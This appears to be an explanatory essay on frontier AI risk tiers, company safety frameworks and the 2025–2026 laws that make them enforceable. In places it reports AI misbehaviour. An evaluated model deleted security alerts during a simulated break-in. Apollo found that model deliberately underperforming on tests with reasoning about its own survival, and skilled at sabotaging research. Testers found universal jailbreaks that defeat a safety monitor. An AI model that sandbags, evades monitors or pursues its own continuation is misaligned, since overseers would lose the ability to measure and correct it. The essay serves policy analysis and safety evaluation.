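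OpenAI had studied past attacks and concluded that the severe ones all required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and doing so consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test for each. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional hacking puzzles. It scored 90% on known flaws in web applications, up from 87%. It improved most in simulated break-ins to computer networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8.

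A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. At that standard, a model that succeeds only 10% of the time still has about an 81% chance of passing:

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do at its best. It is less informative about real attacks, in which failed attempts may alert defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that its simulated networks had no defenders who might interrupt the model.

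In one scenario the model set off alarms, found a key in a system log, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI had left that route open unintentionally. After staff closed it, the model kept trying similar approaches without success.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the thresholds on all three tests, which OpenAI considered necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The outside evidence was weaker, as the security company Irregular found that the model could not solve any of the challenges in its test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI applied the High safeguards because it could not rule the ability out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post, where he called it the company's first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). People who saw only that post would have thought that OpenAI had measured the ability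 rather than presumed it.

The safeguards included training to refuse harmful requests, monitoring of conversations, action against suspicious accounts, and an identity check for people who often use the riskier functions. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks that would defeat the monitor and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the release because of these jailbreaks, partly because it could still detect and ban the people who used them.

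OpenAI was less cautious about the model's use inside the company. Its 2025 framework appeared to require safeguards against misbehaviour by any High cybersecurity model before large-scale use by staff. OpenAI now called that wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes. Its monitoring of staff use suggested that the model seldom misbehaved, but the monitoring took place afterwards, so it could not prevent harm.

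For outside users, OpenAI assumed that a model had any ability the company could not rule out, but for its own staff, it assumed until evidence appeared that the model lacked any ability the company could not measure well.

### Why act without proof

The case for the "cannot rule out" rule is that safeguards can be worth having even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose that a company can add safeguards for $20 million. Without them, the model has a probability p of contributing to an attack that causes $10 billion in losses, and the safeguards would avert 80% of the loss. They are worth their cost if:

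p × 0.8 × $10 billion > $20 million

p > 0.25%

To leave the safeguards out, the company would have to show that the probability is below 1 in 400, which no current test can do. Testers would have to stage about 1,200 realistic attempts, and see every one fail, to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.25%. Anthropic's trial had at most ten people in a group. Even 1,200 failures would only put an upper limit on the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the company would still have to guess how many people might try.

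The break-even probability depends heavily on the price of the safeguards. For a halt in training that costs $500 million, the same calculation gives 6.25%. A company can therefore reasonably add filters on a suspicion and still ask for better evidence before it stops a large training run. If the company expected to pay only a tenth of the damage and ignored the rest, it would not add the $20 million safeguards until the probability reached 2.5%. This is one reason to have someone other than the developer set the standard.

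### When every new model is in the same tier

One objection is that a company that can't rule out an ability in this year's model probably won't be able to rule it out in next year's more capable one. Every later model would then enter the same tier, which would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

OpenAI's record mostly supports this. In August 2025, it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High for biology and gave almost the same explanation as it had for ChatGPT agent. GPT-5.3-Codex received the same rating. A year later, OpenAI treated its updated GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

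A tier that includes every new model can still serve as a minimum standard. The ratings also still distinguished between fields, since OpenAI ruled out a High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex in AI self-improvement. But once all new models are in one tier, even a large rise in capability triggers no further controls until a model reaches the next tier. The test for the next tier then matters most, and in 2025 the tests for the highest tiers were less developed than those for the tiers below.

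The rule would be less blunt if companies had evidence strong enough to move a model back to a lower tier. After Opus 4 launched, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether the companies' tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Quizzes and written plans can't answer this question, because making a weapon takes laboratory work.

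### A trial with real laboratory work

Hong and colleagues tested the question in practice in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomised trial of its kind. They assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either language models or only the internet. The tasks used techniques with both peaceful and harmful applications. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare and tended to be very short or have no more than ten participants.

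The success rate was 5.2% for people with language models and 6.6% for people with only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded in the first and five in the second. The researchers also estimated, in an analysis they designed after seeing the results, that the models made success on an individual task about 1.4 times as likely. This is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, because researchers who already know the results have more freedom to find a pattern.

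The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is also a reason for caution about results from written tasks, such as the 2.5-fold gain in Anthropic's planning trial. But it had too few successes to rule out an effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 6, which would nearly double the internet group's rate.

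The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. A later model might be better at noticing a beginner's mistakes or explaining how to fix them. The trial also can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist. It does provide a baseline, and if someone repeated it each year with the same tasks, a rise in the success rate would be a useful warning. But a company could not wait for such a trial before every release. It would probably have to assume at first that its model can help beginners, then use the results to decide whether to relax the controls.

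### Green, yellow and red in Shanghai

A middle tier is another way to deal with uncertainty. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework that sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight before work proceeds, and one that crosses a red line may face limits on further development or release.

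The laboratory then tested a range of frontier models in seven areas of risk. None crossed a red line, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

| Risk | Where the laboratory placed the models |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, several reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, several reasoning models yellow |
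| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |

The yellow zone lets a developer respond to an early sign without claiming that a model is dangerous. But it can come to include most models, as it already had for persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework three months earlier. The boundaries between zones also depend on the tests used. The prescribed tests for biology include benchmarks such as LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory research. Claude Opus 4 matched or beat the human score on three of the four LAB-Bench tasks that Anthropic used, but Anthropic still could not tell whether the model had crossed the company's threshold.

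### Models that recognise a test

All these decisions assume that a model tries its best when tested. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, evaluated GPT-5.3-Codex before release and found that it sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when it had not been given a goal that would explain this. In some cases it reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. This reasoning implies that the model recognised it was being tested and that its answers might affect what happened to it.

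This damages low scores much more than high ones. A model can't fake its way through a hard virology task, but it can easily fail one. Suppose that testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails their test, and a model with it fails 10% of the time by bad luck. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is:

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%

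If a model with the ability also has a 20% chance of holding back, it fails 28% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 11%. The remaining danger is more than twice as large even though the score is the same.

Companies can correct for some of this. OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a model can't lower its rating by declining to answer. A deliberately wrong answer is harder to spot. Testers can read the model's reasoning, as Apollo did. But Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex mixed far more non-English words into its reasoning than GPT-5 had, which can make the reasoning harder to follow.

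The underperformance in biology probably did little harm, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High there. Underperformance would matter more in AI self-improvement, where OpenAI ruled out High partly because the model scored slightly lower than its predecessor on a test of real research problems. Nobody reported that the model held back on that test. Apollo also found that the model outperformed human experts at sabotaging AI research in simple simulations, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being unable to cause harm.

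## July 2025 to September 2026: risk tiers enter the law

For two years, companies' risk tiers were promises they could break without violating any law. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since made some of these promises enforceable against the largest developers. All four leave companies to write their own tiers, but the EU prescribes what the tiers must contain, while the American states require companies to publish their safety rules and follow them.

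### What a European risk tier must contain

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, but it gives few details. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides them. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting explain that the chapter is one way to meet the Act's duties. A developer that doesn't sign must meet them some other way, and signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

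A signatory must write a framework that covers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

For each of the four risks, the company must define tiers by what a model can do, and it may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must also describe in general terms the safeguards it would need at each tier. OpenAI had not defined safeguards for its Critical tier, so it would probably have to add them to meet this rule.

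The company must then forecast when it will have a model in a higher tier than any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it must explain its assumptions. For example, a company whose best model is in tier 2 for cyberattacks might put the chance of a tier 3 model at 20% within six months and 60% within a year. This may be the most useful requirement in the chapter, because a company that expects to reach tier 3 soon will find it hard to justify having no plan for protecting the model's weights.

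The Code also requires a safety margin, but sets no number. The margin must be "appropriate" and allow for improvements after the test, for abilities the testers failed to draw out, and for safeguards that stop working. In the invented break-in test, suppose real danger begins at 30 completed break-ins. If the company expects better tools to raise a model's score by a quarter, and thinks its testers may have missed another tenth, it should act at:

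30 / (1.25 × 1.1) ≈ 22 break-ins

A company would act at 24 if it trusted its testers completely and at 18 if it expected tools to add half, and it could call either margin appropriate.

### When a signatory must test and when it must stop

Anthropic's first policy set fixed intervals between tests. Under the European Commission's Code, each company chooses and justifies its own trigger points for testing. A trigger could be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or an expansion to more users. At each one, the company runs lighter tests, which may be fully automated, and investigates further if the results are worrying.

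The company must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, and again if later changes seriously undermine its case that the model is safe. Its testers must be as skilled as the attackers they are worried about, and must guard against models that deliberately underperform on tests. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless the company searched early and found none, or the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed.

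The Code's rule on stopping covers development and internal use as well as sale. A signatory may proceed only if it has determined the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going on. Several companies' voluntary policies had no such condition for development. But the Code lets each signatory decide what is acceptable, and it sets no maximum probability of harm.

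The security rules apply throughout development. A company must protect its weights against, among others, a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million, roughly equivalent to the criminal syndicates in RAND's SL3. It must also plan for insiders, who under the Code include senior researchers and the AI models themselves. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement. The Code calls for companies to register every copy of unreleased weights, encrypt them and limit who can access them. A model weaker than one that anybody can download is exempt, since a thief would have no reason to steal it.

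Before release, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and which future conditions would undermine that judgement. The company does not need official approval to release the model. The report is due by the day the model goes on the market, but the office can allow 15 more working days if the company sends an interim version, so the full report may arrive after release.

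### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require safeguards, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are much stronger than any American state's, but the Commission has had little time to use them. Until it challenges a company's tiers, nobody will know how weak a tier it will accept. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would push companies towards safer practices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought it might also shape expectations outside Europe. Both judgements appeared in the same month as the Code, before anyone could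 observe its effects.

### California: the company's own rules become binding

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework describes how the company defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds "may include" several tiers, so a company may also use just one. If a company breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

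The state defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

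California's threshold is much lower than the ones the companies had set for themselves. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would meet it but fall far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition. A company that publishes its old tiers unchanged may therefore overlook harms that the law covers.

Under the law, information that a model provides doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if it is already public in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore can't discount information because a rival's model also provides it, a comparison that Anthropic had ruled out in 2023.

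The framework must explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, and how it handles an internally used model that gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company's report on a newly released model is public, whereas the EU requires companies to make similar disclosures to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

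Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. This is a serious gap because the harm may come long after the theft.

### New York and Illinois

New York came closer to setting its own limit. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Negotiations with the governor removed this ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

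The remaining provisions are close to the California law, though some are stricter. Developers must describe their safeguards "in detail" and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the resulting law.

Illinois added an outside check with SB 315, which, like New York's law, takes effect in January 2027. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Large developers must publish a framework and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. They must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

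The Illinois law's new element is a yearly audit by an independent third party. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its procedures work. The company publishes a redacted copy of the audit report, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

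The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, so a company with weak tiers could pass every audit. Akerman, another law firm, compares the law to securities regulation because the state requires disclosure and doesn't judge which models are good or bad.

| Rule | Who writes the tiers | How the authorities enforce them | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The company, in a prescribed format | The Commission can demand changes, order a recall or impose fines under the AI Act | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
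| California SB 53 | The company | Up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | The company, "in detail" | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; yearly audits from 2028 | 72 hours |

The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and the department set up a task force the following month. California and New York do let a company meet their incident-reporting requirements by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois lets a federal standard replace more of its requirements, according to Wilson Sonsini, but only if the standard also matches its rules on risk assessments and independent audits.

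### Washington's accord and China's approach

The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, so a company that broke it would face no penalty beyond possible embarrassment.

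China's binding rules have focused on services for the public. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI exempted organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not have covered a model used only inside a laboratory.

Chinese experts have nevertheless recommended something closer to a tiered rule. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, came from a programme jointly led by a Beijing researcher and a Cambridge researcher, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Huawei. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends setting capability thresholds in advance, testing for dangerous abilities before deployment and keeping the option to shut a system down. It defines frontier AI by capability and uses no compute threshold.

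The report is evidence of what Chinese experts and companies are willing to discuss. It doesn't represent any government's position, so it doesn't show what Chinese law requires. Its survey of 24 countries, with data to the end of August 2026, found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in testing and verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

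### A model that never leaves the company

The rules differ most for a model that its developer never sells. A hypothetical San Francisco company has $2 billion in yearly revenue, has signed the EU Code, and sells older models in Europe. It trains a model called Heron with 3e26 FLOP. For nine months, 800 employees use it for programming and research, but the company never releases it.

A template from METR (2025) could help the company draft one framework for both sets of rules, since it draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. But METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either, and does not believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

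| What happens | EU Code | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Heron is in training | Lighter tests at the company's own trigger points; protection for the weights | The published framework must cover threshold tests and security for unreleased weights |
| Heron reaches a new cyber tier | Work continues only if the company judges the risk acceptable, with a margin | The company must do whatever its framework promises |
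| Staff begin to use Heron widely | The same judgement applies to internal use | The company follows its own review process and sends the state confidential summaries |
| A thief copies the weights, but nobody is hurt | Initial report within 5 days | No incident report |
| Heron deceives its monitors during ordinary work, with no immediate harm | No incident report | Report within 15 days if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
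| The company retires Heron without releasing it | No Model Report for Heron | No public report on Heron |

Each set of rules covers a type of incident that the other does not. California's rule on deception is especially useful for internal models, because deception may be the only early sign that a model is undermining its developer's controls.

Heron's legal position in Europe is less certain than it appears in the table. The AI Act's duties mostly apply to companies that place a model on the European market, which this company hasn't done with Heron. But one of the Act's recitals, which explain the law without creating duties, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The company could argue that its promises under the Code don't legally bind it for Heron, but the Commission could dispute this.

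The AI Office might still hear about Heron indirectly. A Model Report on one of the company's other models must describe how more advanced models may differ from current ones and mention any change in the wider risks that the office needs to know about. California would receive the confidential summaries, but the public would see only the general framework. If the company decided not to run a test, neither government could learn much about what it would have shown.

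### Who should write the tiers

One argument for letting companies write their own rules is that developers see a model's abilities first and know which tests have stopped working. A legislature that had written a specific biology quiz into law in 2024 would now be requiring a test that almost every new model passes. The EU Code allows better methods by recognising any alternative that achieves equal or superior safety. Laws that rely on company-written rules are also easier to pass. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the trade group TechNet opposed even SB 53 unless it was amended, though that position may have predated the latest changes to the bill.

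But knowing how to test a model doesn't qualify a company to decide how much danger other people should accept. A workshop report by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an "unacceptable" level of risk requires people to decide how much risk they will accept. The state laws let companies avoid much of that decision. California's law specifies more than 50 casualties but doesn't say how likely they must be before a risk is "material". Two developers could both publish frameworks that meet the law even if one treated a 1 in 1,000 chance per year as material and the other set the threshold at 1 in 20.

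Making a company's promises binding can also discourage it from making good ones. Suppose one company promises to halt training when a model completes 30 break-ins, and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both continue training after their models complete 35, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. The first company could also raise its limit to 40. California would require it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but the company wouldn't need the state's consent. New York makes vague promises harder to defend by requiring detail, and the EU does so more directly by requiring measurable tiers.

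Weak penalties make this worse. Suppose Heron's developer saves $20 million by giving staff access six weeks before its security is ready, in breach of its own framework. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so the company comes out ahead even if it is certain to be caught. The maximum European fine would be 3% of $2 billion, or $60 million. If that fine applied, it would outweigh the saving whenever the chance of receiving it, q, satisfied:

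q × $60 million > $20 million

q > 1/3

In both places, a company that breaks the rules also risks lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassed staff. The state could also fine it for several violations. Still, a $1 million fine seems unlikely to deter a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run.

Under a better arrangement, regulators would set the limits on risk, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended, and an outside body would check whether each company's tests fit them. The EU has part of this arrangement, since its Commission can reject a company's reasoning, and Illinois will soon have independent auditors. Neither has set the probability of harm that it will tolerate. Until one does, an auditor can check whether a company stopped where it promised to, but has no legal standard for judging whether it should have stopped sooner.

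## February to June 2026: companies rewrite their tiers

A law that holds a company to its own tiers is only as strict as those tiers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise to pause and most of the AI Safety Levels. Google followed in April with a framework that sets fewer conditions on further training than on release.

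### Why Anthropic gave up fixed levels

Anthropic explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so staff could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time the studies ended. Anthropic had added safeguards anyway, as it did for Claude Opus 4. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act, and it had a weak case for this while it was unsure of the risk itself.

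ASL-3 had proved practical to implement, but Anthropic now thought that a single company might be unable to build the protection it had sketched for the higher levels. It cited RAND's finding that SL5 was not yet achievable. Anthropic could have made ASL-4 easy to meet by defining it loosely, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

The explanation is candid, but Anthropic had already said in its original policy that it would stop if it could not meet a level.

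The term "ASL" now refers only to protections Anthropic already has in place. For future models, Anthropic asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained but does not specify which controls would support that argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, pairs each of four capability thresholds with two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set whatever its rivals do. It recommends the second set to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them alone.

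| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training produce and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| CB-2: the model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply such protections to more kinds of use; advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near SL4 |
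| High-stakes misalignment: a model with wide access could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Describe the model's abilities, its behaviour and the monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that models won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research: AI replaces Anthropic's researchers or doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical development work; systematic tests of the model's behaviour | Strong arguments covering states, insiders with the most access and the models themselves, probably with security near SL4 |

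### What CB-1 and CB-2 mean

CB stands for "chemical and biological". CB-1 is close to the weapons threshold in Anthropic's 2024 policy, without the nuclear and radiological weapons.

CB-2 covers new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, or more. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace that specialist, from designing the agent to spreading it. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so Anthropic can't excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's newer one. Anthropic rewrote this definition in May 2026 to describe the danger more accurately.

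Anthropic's plan for CB-2 falls short of what it recommends to the industry. The company thinks a model at this level probably needs security near SL4, which should stop most standard operations by state-backed groups. For its own models, it promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3, which does not cover states that target the company. Anthropic may well do more than it promises, but a model could cross CB-2 without triggering any commitment to better security.

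### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It describes the tests and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and explains why the benefits justify it. The report covers every public model, and any internal model that significantly increases the risk from misalignment or automated research. At a minimum, these internal models include those that carry out large-scale research entirely on their own. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has publicly analysed, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days.

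This gives outsiders more information about internal deployment than a report at release would. But staff can start using the model before the analysis is published. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. The policy requires an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, which may be private.

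The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of public goals, which Anthropic distinguishes from hard commitments. In February, for example, Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to develop an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with reward programmes it had run from April to September.

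A goal with a deadline and a measurable comparison is more useful than a promise to improve. However, Anthropic itself judges whether it has met its goals, and missing one would not by itself delay a model.

### The promise to pause becomes conditional

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 commits it to a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the automated-research threshold.

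In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. For example, if Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months to secure the weights, it may resume when its rivals catch up after six months, even though the work is unfinished.

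In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can show that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match their protections or delay until it does. This duty doesn't apply if even one of these competitors can't show that the risk is contained, or if Anthropic lacks strong evidence that it can. For example, if Anthropic has three such competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it has about a 51% chance of getting it about all three.

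In April, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause in any other circumstances, and it used that freedom later in 2026 when it held back some training. But a company is always free to pause, so the sentence creates no commitment that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

### The argument over stopping alone

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, it said, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

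Whether a pause helps depends on how rivals respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and three careless ones have a 1% chance each. The total is about 3.2%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 3%. If its customers and researchers move to the other three and raise their risk to 1.1% each, the total rises to about 3.3%. A rise of about 7% in the rivals' risk, to 1.07% each, would cancel the benefit of the pause.

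The pause looks much better if the developer that stops is as dangerous as the others. The total risk then falls from 4% to 3%, and the rivals' risk would have to rise by a third to cancel the reduction. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on Anthropic being considerably safer than its competitors, which outsiders can't easily check.

Critics reply that companies are most tempted to cut corners when competition is fierce, so a promise to stop that gives way under competition doesn't bind when it would be most useful. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi reports policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that in version 3 Anthropic abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. If every developer adopted Anthropic's terms, each could wait for proof that the others were being careful.

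Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin by listing decisions that he considered sacrifices, including supporting SB 53, aggressively filtering biological content and delaying its Mythos model. Zvi agrees that the sacrifices were substantial. These decisions are good evidence that the company sometimes restrains itself, but a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know whether Anthropic will do so again.

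Anthropic could also point out that the old promise did not bind it either, since the board could remove it. The change still matters because it moves the burden of proof. In 2023, Anthropic needed evidence of an emergency before it could loosen its rules, but now it has to delay only if it has evidence about its rivals.

SB 53 may not restore the promise. Anthropic addresses the law in a separate compliance framework, which is presumably the document California would enforce. Calvin says that framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

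### When AI speeds up AI research

All of Anthropic's remaining promises about delay depend on one threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, and the doubling seems likely to bring further acceleration.

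Doubling means two years' progress in one, as in Anthropic's 2024 policy. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress, not the productivity of its researchers, and the two can differ greatly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff told METR that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

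In July, Anthropic also excluded cases where AI only restores an earlier pace of progress. Suppose the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI was 10 points a year on some index. If other causes slow progress to 5 points a year and AI brings it back to 10, AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. Anthropic does not count this, because it may only continue the earlier trend. Progress would have to reach 20 points a year to count.

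That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it is less suited to catching dependence on AI. A company could leave most of its research to models it doesn't fully understand without its progress speeding up.

The threshold is also hard to measure. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than 2-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet" on whether the models had crossed the threshold.

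METR's later estimate of 1.9-fold has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors), Zvi quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one the direction of the company's research.

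Acting on a forecast is the right approach here, because a company that needs six months to confirm that its pace has doubled will by then have made a year's progress at the old pace. But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That worry is legitimate and will probably recur at this threshold, because the best evidence of acceleration often describes how to achieve it.

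Once the threshold is met, Anthropic has to carry out the security research, logging and testing in its own plan, but it does not have to stop training. It has to delay only if one of the two competitor conditions also holds. Under the previous policy, if a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic might have had to halt the pretraining of equally capable models until security caught up.

### Google's tracked and critical levels

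Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, keeps the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) that Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. It adds Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) below them for significant but not severe harm.

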